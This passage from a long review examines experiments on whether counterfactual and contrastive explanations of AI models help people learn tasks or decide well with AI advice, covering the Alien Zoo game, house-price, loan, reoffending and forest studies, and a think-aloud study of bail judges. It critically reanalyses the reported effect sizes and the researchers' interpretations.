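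Of 100 people recruited, 74 passed the quality checks, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. Both groups improved, but contrary to expectation, the closest group ended with larger packs, and the difference was significant in rounds 11 and 12. The interaction between group and round was significant (p = 0.017), but its partial eta squared was 0.029, which Kuhl and colleagues call relatively small.

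Kuhl and colleagues explain the result by noting that "plausible" has another meaning in psychology. On one account, people find an imagined alternative plausible when it differs little from what happened, so the closest counterfactuals were more plausible to the players. Resemblance to the data could not help the players because they didn't know which diets were normal for a shub. The researchers add that a larger gap between the player's diet and the suggestion may be harder to take in, and that a near miss may motivate people to try again.

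There is also a simpler reason. If the suggested diet differs from the player's own only in plant 2, she can tell that plant 2 made the difference. But if the nearest suitable diet in the data also has different amounts of plants 1 and 3, she can't tell that those two changes were irrelevant.

The experiment mostly shows that when plausibility has no meaning for users, moving a counterfactual further from the original input to make it plausible only makes it less helpful. The full data contained every possible combination of plants equally often, and the researchers kept a small sample of it so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. A "plausible" diet was therefore just one that had ended up in the sample, and was no more typical or realistic than an "implausible" one. Plausibility could still be useful in a real data set, where it rules out things like a negative credit amount,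 which people who know the subject would notice.

Even this finding is less reliable than the comparison with no explanation, because of how the early version kept score. The pack started at 10 shubs, and each round the game multiplied it by a growth rate of up to 2, so a player who doubled the pack every round would have finished with 40,960. The researchers later switched to adding and subtracting shubs. The preprint of the other study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), explains that a few people with enormous packs could have driven the results under the old system.

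The early rule was also easier to exploit. Growth rose with plant 2 if the diet had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5, and Kuhl and colleagues mention no exception at six leaves. Read literally, the rule made six leaves of every plant a perfect diet. If a few more players in the closest group tried it early on, the group's average would have risen sharply in the last rounds. Real differences in learning would also appear late, so the curves can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. The researchers ask for confirmation in a larger study, which seems right.

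The closest group also didn't know more about the rule. When asked which of the five plants mattered, it sorted 2.9 correctly on average and the plausible group sorted 3.2, but the difference wasn't significant. The two groups found the feedback about equally helpful, with average ratings of 3.70 and 3.64 out of 5.

### How it could have been better, or worse

Psychologists call a counterfactual upward if it describes a better outcome and downward if it describes a worse one. They broadly agree that upward counterfactuals help people prepare to do better next time. The effect of downward ones is harder to predict, since the thought that things could have been worse may bring relief and complacency or may serve as a warning.

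Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, tested both kinds of counterfactual with the easier rule. They analysed games played by 158 people in four groups. After every second round, one group saw diets that would have been better, another saw diets that would have been worse, and a third saw one of each. The control group saw only its own choices.

All four groups improved, and the upward group improved most. It did better than the control group from round 4, the downward group from round 7 and the mixed group from round 8. The mixed group did better than the control group over the last five rounds and better than the downward group over the last two. The downward group did not do significantly better than the control group, which had no explanations.

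Kuhl and colleagues attribute this to regulatory fit, a term from psychology for a match between a person's goal and the way information is framed. The players wanted to improve, and the upward counterfactuals showed them how. According to the theory, such a match makes people more motivated and persistent. The researchers conclude that an explanation works best when it fits the task.

This is sensible practical advice, but the experiment did not measure motivation, and the groups would rank the same way if participants simply copied the better diets they were shown. The upward group had two better diets to copy after every second round, the mixed group had one, and the other two groups had none. The theory also predicts that people find a task more satisfying when the framing fits, but the groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations (p = 0.147).

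The downward group did poorly even though its counterfactuals described the model just as accurately as the upward group's. A player who learns that two leaves of plant 2 would have been worse than her three has good reason to try four. But she has to draw that conclusion herself, and any average gain from doing so was too small for the experiment to detect. The downward group also knew less about which plants mattered, with 5.2 correct answers out of 10 compared with 6.6 in the upward group.

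Surprisingly, the control group scored 6.7 on the same questions. The researchers suspect this is because many of its members answered "I do not know" and were excluded from the analysis, leaving the more knowledgeable ones. So the study gives evidence that upward counterfactuals taught people more about the rule than downward ones did, but not that they taught more than playing without any explanation.

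### How large the effects are

The three papers report very large standardised mean differences, but these don't mean what the measure usually means. An ordinary d can be recovered from the t statistic and the sizes of the two groups:

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For round 9 of the first experiment, this gives 2.461 × √(1/19 + 1/20) = 0.79, but the paper reports 1.71. The reported effects are larger than the calculated ones throughout the paper. The most likely cause is that the researchers divided by the variation left after their statistical model accounted for differences in skill between players, instead of by the full spread of scores. That variation is smaller, so dividing by it gives a larger effect.

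| Comparison | Players | Rounds with a significant gap | Smallest reported d | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals or none, harder rule | 20, 19 | 9–12 | 1.71 | 0.79 |
| Counterfactuals or none, easier rule | 22, 21 | 5–12 | 1.47 | 0.73 |
| Closest or plausible | 40, 34 | 11–12 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Upward or none | 39, 40 | 4–12 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| Upward or downward | 39, 38 | 7–12 | 1.22 | 0.69 |
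| Upward or mixed | 39, 41 | 8–12 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixed or none | 41, 40 | 8–12 | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixed or downward | 41, 38 | 11–12 | 1.25 | 0.70 |

The figures are for the smallest significant gap in each comparison, so the other significant gaps were larger. For closest against plausible counterfactuals, the recalculated value rises to 0.94 in round 12. The paper seems to have swapped the t statistics for rounds 11 and 12, since each fits the other round's p-value and effect size. The difference in round 11 has a p-value of 0.012, which would not be significant after correcting for tests in twelve rounds.

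Most of these effects are still medium to large. But pack size accumulates, which widens the gaps. If two players both find a diet worth 10 shubs a round, one in round 4 and the other in round 8, the first may finish 40 shubs ahead even though both have learned the same thing and feed the same diet by the end. Kuhl and colleagues list this among the limitations of the direction study. The quality of each player's final diet would be a better measure of what people had learned.

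### Letting players steer the search

In all these experiments the player had to take whatever counterfactual the software produced. In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) adapted the game so that players could influence the counterfactual. Each player visits three planets and has to make a single shub healthy on each. The player has limited time, and each leaf uses up an amount that differs from planet to planet. She sets a range for how many leaves of each plant she is willing to use, and the software looks for a counterfactual within those ranges.

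One group got counterfactuals from UFCE, a method Suffian had developed with colleagues. UFCE looks for the nearest workable diets that change one, two or three plants within the player's ranges, and players saw the nearest one it found. A second group got counterfactuals from DiCE, which generates diverse sets and also accepted the ranges. A control group got no explanations. Only the two groups with explanations could press a help button for suggestions after a failed attempt.

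Of 101 volunteers, 70 passed the checks, with 20 in the UFCE group, 26 in the DiCE group and 24 in the control group. Both groups with explanations scored higher than the control group (p = 0.000002 for UFCE and 0.037 for DiCE), and the UFCE group scored higher than the DiCE group (p = 0.022). Both were also better than the control group at identifying which plants mattered, but did not differ from each other on this measure. The UFCE group agreed more strongly that it had learned from the suggestions (3.85 against 3.39 out of 5), and Suffian and colleagues report that it was also more satisfied and more trusting.

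The higher scores are weak evidence that people learned more from UFCE. In this version of the game, the software shows the player the counterfactual it found and then feeds it to the shub. If UFCE found workable diets more often than DiCE within the ranges that players set, its group would score higher without having learned more. The two methods tied on the question about relevant plants, which depends less on the software.

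One detail does fit the earlier result on closeness. Players in the DiCE group more often changed plants 1 and 3, neither of which made any difference. A method designed to produce diverse counterfactuals may vary such plants to increase diversity, and a player who sees them vary may reasonably think they matter.

The study also doesn't show whether giving people control is what helped, because both methods let players set ranges. A 2026 experiment in Karlsruhe tested this more directly by varying how much control people had over how counterfactuals were generated. Control changed how they explored but did not improve their understanding on objective measures.

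### Contrasting the AI's answer with the person's own

None of the game studies tested players after taking the explanations away. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues made people's skill without the AI one of their main outcomes. They worried that people who rely on an AI for advice don't get better at a task, or even get worse. They suspected that this is partly because ordinary explanations justify the AI's answer without accounting for what the person was thinking.

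Their system therefore predicts which answer a person is likely to give and explains why the AI's choice is better. In Miller's terms, the predicted human answer is the foil. The explanation compares two answers to the same case, unlike a counterfactual in the Alien Zoo, which changes the input (the diet) until the same model gives a different result.

The task was to choose suitable exercise for people described in short profiles. In an invented example, a man with bad knees wants to get fitter. Most people would recommend running, but the AI recommends swimming. An ordinary explanation might list the benefits of swimming for the heart, but running has those benefits too, so someone who had running in mind would not learn where she went wrong. A contrastive explanation would be that swimming puts less strain on the knees. A counterfactual might be that the AI would have recommended running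 if the man's knees had been healthy, which conveys much the same information less directly.

In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved participants' independent decisions more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice. Accuracy with the AI's help did not fall, even though making people think about their own answer could have led them to follow good advice less often.

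This result is the best evidence in this group of studies that an explanation can teach a skill people still have when the advice is removed. However, the gain was measured against another kind of explanation, not against advice alone. It also came from contrastive explanations, so it isn't evidence that counterfactual ones have the same effect. The result does suggest why counterfactuals might fail to teach, since the nearest change to an input is chosen without regard to what the learner misunderstands.

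### From feeding shubs to real decisions

Suffian and colleagues argue that their game is a valid proxy for real situations in which novices must rely on an automated explanation, such as receiving a diabetes risk assessment or choosing investments. Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusions to novices exploring an unfamiliar subject, a more cautious position that is easier to defend.

The biggest difference is that the model in the Alien Zoo can't be wrong in any way that hurts the player. Its output sets the number of shubs, so any diet that raises the output is good by definition, and following the counterfactuals is always sensible. The games therefore can't measure over-reliance. A model that predicts diabetes, by contrast, can be wrong, so a counterfactual that lowers a patient's predicted risk may not lower her actual risk.

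The players could also make any change they liked, and changing one plant never affected another, as Kuhl and colleagues point out. The same is seldom true of a loan applicant's circumstances. The shubs responded within seconds and followed the same rule throughout, while a patient may wait years to find out whether a change of diet worked, and will never know what would have happened without it.

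Prior beliefs are another difference. The researchers chose aliens so that participants would have no prior beliefs that could affect the results. But the people who used SafeLimit had beliefs about alcohol, and when the app's verdicts contradicted those beliefs, they mostly kept answering as before. Someone with firm views about healthy eating may respond the same way to a counterfactual about her own diet.

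The results should apply best to people who can change the inputs, try repeatedly and succeed when the model's output improves. A refused borrower who may apply again is in roughly that position, although she gets fewer attempts and each one demands more of her. The Alien Zoo results support giving her close counterfactuals that describe a better outcome, provided she can act on them. The loan officer's position is different because he judges each applicant once and has to notice when the model's advice is bad.

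The exercise task is closer to his situation, because participants had to judge cases as they stood and the researchers checked what they could do alone. But a short online session provides little evidence about whether the skill would last for months, or whether professionals who already know the subject would benefit. A realistic task also doesn't guarantee that people learn from explanations, since a study in which people estimated house prices found no such transfer.

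## Lay people deciding with an AI's advice in view

Unlike players in the Alien Zoo, people who can see an AI's advice when they decide have to work out when to follow it. An explanation might help them tell good advice from bad. It might also just make them follow the advice more often, and if the AI is better at the task than they are, that alone will raise their scores.

### Estimating house prices

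In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 online workers to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with a model's help. The houses came from an artificial data set that imitates the real market. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used ten features, such as living area and year of construction, and explained 77% of the variation in price among houses outside its training data. The researchers chose not to tune it much further because they didn't want people to rely on it every time.

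Each participant saw one kind of explanation throughout. The AI-only control group saw just the model's prediction. A second group also saw feature importance scores, a form of feature attribution. Of the other two groups, one saw point counterfactuals and the other saw interval counterfactuals, both of which described a similar house that the model would have priced €50,000 lower. For example, if the model prices a 120 m² house at €400,000, a point counterfactual might be that it would have predicted €350,000 if the house had 106 m². The interval version might be that any area between 94 and 106 m² would have lowered the prediction to €350,000 or less. In the experiment, each range covered a tenth of the feature's full span.

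| Block | What participants saw | What they did | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 houses) | Features, prediction, explanation | Estimated the true price | Only the interval group had significantly smaller errors |
| 2 (20 houses) | Features | Estimated the true price and the AI's prediction | No significant differences |
| 3 (30 houses) | Features, with three of the ten hidden in half the trials | Chose the AI or themselves to make the estimate | The interval group chose the AI more often, but only with all features visible |

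The researchers transformed and rescaled the errors, so the results for the first block are in standard deviations. Errors were slightly lower than in the control group, by 0.164 with interval counterfactuals (p < 0.05), 0.123 with point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and 0.097 with feature importance (p = 0.163).

The price errors measure how accurate people's decisions were, although Röber and colleagues treat them as a measure of how well people understood the model. The second block tested understanding more directly, by asking people what the AI would predict. By then they had seen 20 predictions with explanations, and after each new house they saw the true price, the AI's prediction and the explanation. None of the explanations made people significantly better than the control group at predicting the AI's output, or at estimating prices without its help.

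In the third block, participants' chance of winning a £50 gift card fell as the errors of whichever estimator they had chosen added up. The interval group's coefficient for choosing the AI was 3.989 (p < 0.01), which multiplies the odds by about 54. It may be this large partly because the analysis allowed for each person's general tendency to choose the AI, which can produce very large coefficients when most people make the same choice nearly every time. Participants chose without seeing the AI's prediction or an explanation, so the result shows that interval counterfactuals had made people more willing to trust the AI in general, not that they had learned which of its predictions to trust.

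When three features were hidden, all the groups chose the AI in most trials and the difference between them disappeared. A person who can't see the living area or the year of construction has a good reason to let the AI decide, whatever explanations she has seen.

The paper first gives the counterfactual's target price as €50,000 below the true price, then as €50,000 below the model's prediction. The researchers probably used the prediction. If they used the true price, the counterfactuals in the first block contained a clue to the answer that the control group never got.

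### Are intervals better than points?

In their abstract, Röber and colleagues claim that the results clearly show the "superiority" of interval explanations over the other types, but their tests don't support this. Intervals beat the control group and point counterfactuals narrowly failed to, which doesn't show that intervals beat points. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion that the explanation types did not differ significantly from each other.

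The published coefficient for points, 0.123 with a p-value of 0.079, implies a standard error of about 0.07, as do the figures for feature importance. The gap between intervals and points is 0.164 − 0.123 = 0.041, a little over half a standard error, and gaps of that size are common by chance. If the interval group's standard error was also 0.07, its p-value against the control group was about 0.02, which would just miss significance after a standard correction for three comparisons.

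So the experiment gives modest evidence that intervals help with price estimates, and slightly weaker evidence that points do. It doesn't show that point counterfactuals are useless, and Röber and colleagues cite several experiments in which point counterfactuals improved performance. One of these, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports benefits from counterfactual explanations in a large experiment on people working with software agents.

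*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for intervals because it compared the two forms directly. In the study, 252 people saw explanations of rejected loan applications. The explanations gave either a single altered application or a region of them, as numbers, sentences or pictures. The people who saw regions scored significantly higher on twelve questions about the lender's model, felt that they understood it better and were more confident in their answers. The style of presentation changed how long people took but not how much they understood.

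The advantage arises partly because a region contains many counterfactual points, so people asked whether a changed application would succeed can often just check whether it falls inside. This could help the refused applicant from the first section, since she would learn whether £52,000 is enough as well as £50,000. But VanNostrand and colleagues asked their participants to imagine being applicants, not to judge whether the model's decision was a good one, so the experiment can't show whether regions help people who decide with an AI's advice.

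### How following a better adviser raises accuracy

The interval group had smaller errors in the first block and chose the AI more often in the third. Greater trust in the AI could explain both, because Röber and colleagues found that people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. Suppose a house is worth €400,000, the AI predicts €430,000 and a participant's own guess is €500,000. If she settles halfway between the two, she is wrong by €65,000. If she trusts the AI more and moves four-fifths of the way to its figure, that alone reduces her error to €44,000.

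The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. Imagine someone who judges 60% of cases correctly by herself, whether or not the AI gets them right. In some cases, picked at random, she takes the AI's verdict without thinking. In the rest she uses her own judgement. If r is the share of cases in which she takes the AI's verdict, a is the AI's accuracy and h is her own, then

her accuracy with advice = h + r × (a − h)

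Increasing r improves her score when the AI is more accurate than she is (a − h is positive) and lowers it when the AI is less accurate.

| AI right in | Takes its verdict blindly in | Agrees with right advice | Agrees with wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 25% | 56 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 65 |
| 80 of 100 | 75% | 72 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 75 |
| 40 of 100 | 25% | 28 of 40 | 33 of 60 | 55 |
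| 40 of 100 | 75% | 36 of 40 | 51 of 60 | 45 |

In the top two rows, she gains ten correct decisions while her over-reliance rises from 11 to 17 cases out of 20. She is no better at knowing when to trust the AI, since she still chooses at random which cases to follow it on. An explanation that made her follow the AI more would look useful in an experiment with the 80% model and harmful in one with the 40% model.

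With better judgement, she might agree with 72 of the 80 right recommendations but still with only 11 of the 20 wrong ones. She would then make 72 + 9 = 81 correct decisions, more than she or the AI could make alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call this complementary performance. They point out that earlier studies had found improvements from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best team of person and AI. Under those conditions, people can improve by following the AI blindly.

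*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that seeing an AI's prediction tended to make people more accurate, and that the AI's accuracy was the best predictor of theirs. It found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation made a meaningful difference.

The formula may also explain a result that puzzled Röber and colleagues. Men made larger errors than women and chose the AI less often, even after the researchers controlled for education, age and experience with AI. The researchers suggest that women understood the model better and therefore trusted it more. But people who give more weight to a good model's predictions will make smaller errors whether or not they understand the model.

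Röber and colleagues say that a future experiment should vary the model's accuracy to test whether people's trust is warranted. Until one does, the house-price results could mean that intervals made people more willing to follow a model that happened to be more accurate than they were.

### Loan decisions when the AI is often wrong

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, included enough wrong advice to distinguish the two possibilities. They asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications, each described by eleven features. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's verdict, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation each: three similar past applications, a set of feature attributions, an if-then rule or three counterfactuals from DiCE.

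Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without feedback and earned 12 pence for each correct decision. Cau and Spano chose the second eight so that the AI was right on five of them (62.5%), well below the 83% accuracy that participants read on the screen.

Averaged over all six groups, the results were poor:

| AI's advice | AI's confidence | Applications | Agreed with the AI | Decided correctly |
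|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% | 57% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% | 21% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% | 28% |

Participants decided correctly about 52% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with the AI. They agreed with wrong advice more often (77%) than with right advice (69%). These averages include the group without an AI, who could agree with it only by coincidence, but the figures still suggest that people were bad at spotting the AI's mistakes. The AI's stated confidence affected participants much more than its correctness did.

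Cau and Spano report in their abstract that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy". The effect was 0.39 in log-odds (p = 0.0149), which was not significant at the 0.01 threshold they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They also found no significant differences when they compared the groups in pairs. They describe the condition without AI as their baseline. If the 0.39 is measured against that group, it includes any gain from the AI's advice as well as any gain from the counterfactuals.

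Cau and Spano's follow-up analysis separates the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. The effect of counterfactuals on accuracy was +0.87 (p = 0.0015), with an interaction of −0.84 when the advice was right (p = 0.0133). They don't state which cases the +0.87 refers to, but it should be those where the advice was wrong, since the interaction is for right advice. The effect for right advice would then be the sum of the two numbers, 0.03. On this reading, nearly all of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice rather than following correct advice.

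Cau and Spano interpret the numbers differently. In a separate analysis of reliance, they found a positive interaction (0.98) between counterfactuals and right advice, and they conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions. But the interaction only shows that the effect on agreement was higher for right advice than for wrong advice, which can happen because people agree more with right advice or less with wrong advice. The accuracy figures suggest that people agreed less with wrong advice. They imply that agreement changed by +0.03 for right advice and −0.87 for wrong advice, a difference of 0.90, which is close to the 0.98 in the reliance analysis. Both analyses probably reflect the same effect, since a person who agrees with wrong advice is by definition wrong.

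The researchers also suggest that counterfactuals sometimes confuse people when the AI is right. The sum of 0.03 is not evidence of this, because accuracy on those cases stayed about the same.

If people would otherwise have decided 20% of the wrongly advised applications correctly, an effect of +0.87 would raise this to about 37%, or about half an additional correct decision across the three applications. That gain would be small, but blindly following the AI's advice could not produce it, because doing so would have made people do worse on these applications.

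The evidence for this pattern is still weak. The 288 participants were split into six groups, so only about 48 saw counterfactuals, and each of them saw only three wrong recommendations. The researchers found the pattern in an exploratory analysis after their planned test had failed, and they looked for interactions with the AI's confidence as well as with its correctness. The result needs to be replicated with many more cases in which the AI is wrong.

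Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions (p = 0.0152). In their comments, six people called the counterfactuals helpful and six called them unclear or untrustworthy. One person who liked them said that the many changes showed which attributes mattered most. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals may improve people's performance while being harder to understand. If so, this is the reverse of the drink-driving experiments, where people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations without learning detectably more from them. The difference may have to do with format. SafeLimit users read one sentence about one feature, while Cau and Spano's participants had to compare three altered applications with the original in a table of eleven features.

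### Predicting who will reoffend

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) also used DiCE and also found a benefit where the model was wrong, but it found no improvement overall.

Researchers asked 559 online workers in the United States to rate how likely defendants were to commit another crime before trial, from 0 to 10. The defendants came from a public data set about COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that many American courts use. The researchers trained their own model on features such as age, number of prior convictions and type of charge. Each participant rated 30 defendants in one of six conditions.

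A control group saw only the defendants' profiles, and an AI-only control group also saw the model's risk score. Two groups saw feature attributions with the score, one for all features and the other for only the strongest feature in each direction. The remaining two groups saw three counterfactuals that would have moved the defendant across the line between high and lower risk. "Diverse" counterfactuals could change any of the model's six features, while "selective" ones could change only age, prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony.

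The researchers measured accuracy by treating each rating as a probability and subtracting its squared error from 1. If a participant gives a defendant a 7 and he reoffends, she scores 1 − (1 − 0.7)² = 0.91. If he doesn't, she scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. They then worked out how much of the distance between unaided people and the model each group had covered:

| What participants saw | Average score | Share of the distance covered |
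|---|---|---|
| Profile only | about 0.71 | 0 |
| Model's risk score, unexplained | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| With all feature attributions | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| With the two strongest attributions | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| With diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| With selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| The model by itself | 0.80 | 1 |

The figure for the group that saw only the profile can be worked out from the others. The four groups that saw explanations did better than that group (p < 0.005), but all five groups that saw the model's score did worse than the model. No explanation significantly improved on the score alone, and the average for each explanation group was slightly lower. Adding counterfactuals to the score therefore did not help and may have made performance worse.

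The scores are also low in absolute terms. Someone who answered 5 for every defendant would score 0.75, since the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome. People without the model's help scored lower than this, and people with counterfactuals scored about the same.

When Ibrahim and colleagues looked only at false positives and false negatives, the cases where the model had misclassified a defendant, the group with diverse counterfactuals did better than the group with the unexplained score (p < 0.05). No other explanation had this effect. People who simply pay less attention to a model will also do better where it is wrong, so this result doesn't show that diverse counterfactuals helped people notice the model's errors. In the invented example above, the person who takes the AI's verdict in 25% of cases instead of 75% rejects six more wrong recommendations but makes ten fewer correct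 decisions overall. The diverse counterfactual group also did better on the model's errors but no better overall, so it must have done worse where the model was right. In Cau and Spano's experiment, by contrast, people seem to have rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

There is some evidence that participants who saw diverse counterfactuals had a more realistic view of the model. Theirs was the only group whose ratings of the model's accuracy rose and fell with how accurate it had been on the 30 defendants they happened to see. But every group, including the one without explanations, sensibly let the model influence them more when it had been more accurate. Counterfactuals therefore seem to have made people better at reporting the model's accuracy, but no better at taking it into account.

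### Race and the model's score

The model did not use race, but participants saw each defendant's race, as a judge would. In every group, they lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was smallest when the score had no explanation (0.15) and largest when it came with diverse counterfactuals (0.59).

Some participants did this on purpose. One wrote that they had assumed the algorithm would contain some racism, and so tended to reduce its scores for African Americans. Such an adjustment could make the final ratings fairer if the model was too harsh on Black defendants. Ibrahim and colleagues checked this by comparing how often participants wrongly rated Black and white defendants as high risk. None of the explanations significantly reduced the gap between these rates compared with showing the score alone. The counterfactuals may have made people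 more willing to depart from the model, but there is no good evidence that this made their judgements less biased.

Counterfactuals also did not help people recognise an unfair model. Only the participants who saw all the feature attributions gave fairness ratings that matched the difference in false positive rates they had experienced. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of explanation, since attributions seemed to help people assess fairness and counterfactuals seemed to help them assess accuracy. The combination may be worth trying, but each of these findings is one significant result among many tests, and a combined explanation would give people more to read.

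Participants' comments suggest why the counterfactuals had so little effect. Some complained that the altered defendants were nothing like the real one, with far more convictions, strange crimes or an extreme difference in age. DiCE had generated the examples at random, and people can learn little from such distant cases about how close the real defendant was to getting a different prediction. Another participant objected that the examples showed how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why it had decided as it did.

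But one participant used the counterfactuals much as Yacoby and colleagues had thought a decision-maker might, usually lowering the rating if the defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score. This is reasonable for a borderline case, but it works only if the counterfactual is close to the query case.

### A familiar subject and an unfamiliar one

Almost everybody has some idea of what makes a person likely to reoffend. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) tested whether such familiarity matters by running the same experiment on two subjects. It asked 782 people whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants had said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

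Each person judged 32 cases, and the model was confident in only some of them. For each case, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's and then made a final prediction, which let Wang and Yin see who had changed their minds. This was an advantage over Cau and Spano's design, in which participants saw the advice from the start, so one who agreed with the AI might have been following it or might have thought the same anyway.

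Wang and Yin tested whether an explanation helped people understand a model better, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong. The control group saw only the model's predictions. The other groups also saw one of four explanations: how important each feature was to the model in general, how much each feature contributed to this prediction, the most similar past cases, or counterfactuals.

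The answers depended heavily on the subject. Feature contributions met more of these aims than the other explanations did for reoffending, but many of the explanations met none of them for forests. People can compare an explanation that mentions a defendant's age or past convictions with what they already believe. Most people have no beliefs about how elevation affects spruce, so they can't tell whether a model's use of elevation is sensible.

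VanNostrand and colleagues report that counterfactuals improved people's measured understanding of the reoffending model about as much as feature importance did. With the forest model, counterfactuals only made people feel that they understood it better. That feeling may leave them worse off than people who know they don't understand the model, because it gives them less reason to be cautious when the model's advice is wrong.

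## Judges and therapists using counterfactuals

Most participants so far have been online workers or students who had little experience of the task and were not accountable for mistakes. Professionals might use counterfactuals better because they know the subject, or worse because they already have their own way of deciding. Two small studies had different results. In one, eight judges ignored the explanations. In the other, seven therapists and ten lay people agreed with wrong advice less often when they had the explanations.

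### A risk score at the bail hearing

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what conditions. Yacoby and colleagues studied judges who already made this decision with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool developed by Arnold Ventures. The tool weights nine facts about the defendant (age, the pending charge and seven measures of past dealings with the courts) and produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags a high risk of arrest for violence. A table then turns the results into a recommendation, from release without conditions to detention. Each jurisdiction writes its own table, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations.

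The researchers built their defendants from 500 real cases in an Iowa county. They kept only men charged with non-violent crimes and invented names and dates of birth for them. The software had so few facts about each defendant that it could try every combination. It kept the combinations that differed from the defendant's in one fact and changed the recommendation, so the judges saw a list of one-step changes instead of a single closest counterfactual. One box listed changes that would have led to a milder recommendation, and another listed changes that would have led to a stricter one. For a man who had missed two hearings, the first box might list missing only one, and the second might list having another pending charge.

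In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work. Each judge spent about an hour on a video call. For each case, the judge read the case with the tool's recommendation, made a decision, then saw the counterfactuals and could revise the decision. The first decision therefore serves as an AI-only control for the second. The judges had an average of 16.4 years on the bench and reviewed an average of 4.4 cases each, or about 35 in all.

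### Misread, then set aside

All eight judges at first mistook the counterfactuals for facts. One asked whether the defendant now had only one missed hearing, and what the pending charge was, though there was none. Having two boxes added to the confusion, because a defendant's record could not have become both better and worse. "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" another judge asked. Yacoby and colleagues point out that detaining somebody over a conviction that exists only in an explanation would probably violate his right to due process.

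When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges stopped considering them. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Another said that the decision would stay the same and that they were now even more convinced of it.

The first four judges had received only a short tutorial and some comprehension questions, because the researchers didn't want to influence how they used the explanations. For the other four, who worked in a different state, the researchers added a live presentation with suggested uses. For example, if a defendant is 22 or 23 and his age affects the recommendation, a judge who thinks age is unimportant can adjust for it. All four could then summarise what the explanations meant, but they still misread them at first when they saw them in a case. Once they understood the explanations, they ignored them, as the first four had.

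One judge could imagine using counterfactuals. If a small change would move the recommendation by several steps, this judge would wonder about "the underlying math" and ask somebody to explain it, which is the use the researchers had hoped for. But the judge also said that such a jump might mean the original recommendation was not restrictive enough. So the same counterfactual could make a judge distrust the tool or treat the defendant more harshly.

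Eight people are enough to show that this display is confusing. If they had been a random sample of judges who use the tool, the fact that all eight misread it would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 69% of such judges would. The finding that nobody used the explanations is less secure, since by the same calculation up to 31% of judges might use them. The sample was also not random, because the researchers approached some judges directly and found others through referrals. The cases had no right answers, so the study can't show whether ignoring the counterfactuals made the decisions worse.

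### Is legal training the reason?

Yacoby and colleagues think the judges struggled because of their legal training. Lawyers learn to use counterfactuals about things a person could have done differently, such as whether the plaintiff would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted more carefully. By the time of a bail hearing, a defendant can't change his criminal record, so a judge has no reason to imagine a different one.

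One of the researchers' own examples makes this less convincing. They note that many employment discrimination cases depend on whether a manager would have made the same decision if the employee had been of another race or gender. That question has the same structure as a counterfactual explanation, with the manager in place of the model. The fact being changed is one the employee couldn't have chosen, and the decision is somebody else's. Judges are therefore familiar with this kind of reasoning.

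The difference may be in what they had to decide. In a discrimination case the court assesses the manager's decision, but a judge at a bail hearing hasn't been asked to assess the tool. The judges were correct to reply that the defendant was still the same person, and their reply answered the question before them. If this explanation is right, the same judges might find the counterfactuals useful when deciding whether their court should adopt the tool.

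Many of the judges also gave the recommendation little weight. One claimed never to look at the recommendations in court, and several said they cared more about the charge and the defendant's record. Learning how easily a recommendation would change is little use to a judge who wasn't going to follow it. But their accounts may understate the tool's influence. One judge deferred to it when the scores were very high or very low, another did so for consistency when the disagreement was small, and a third believed that judges had been asked to follow it. Yacoby and colleagues warn that judges have a motive to play down its influence, since relying on a tool might seem to threaten their independence.

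### Scoring stroke patients' movements

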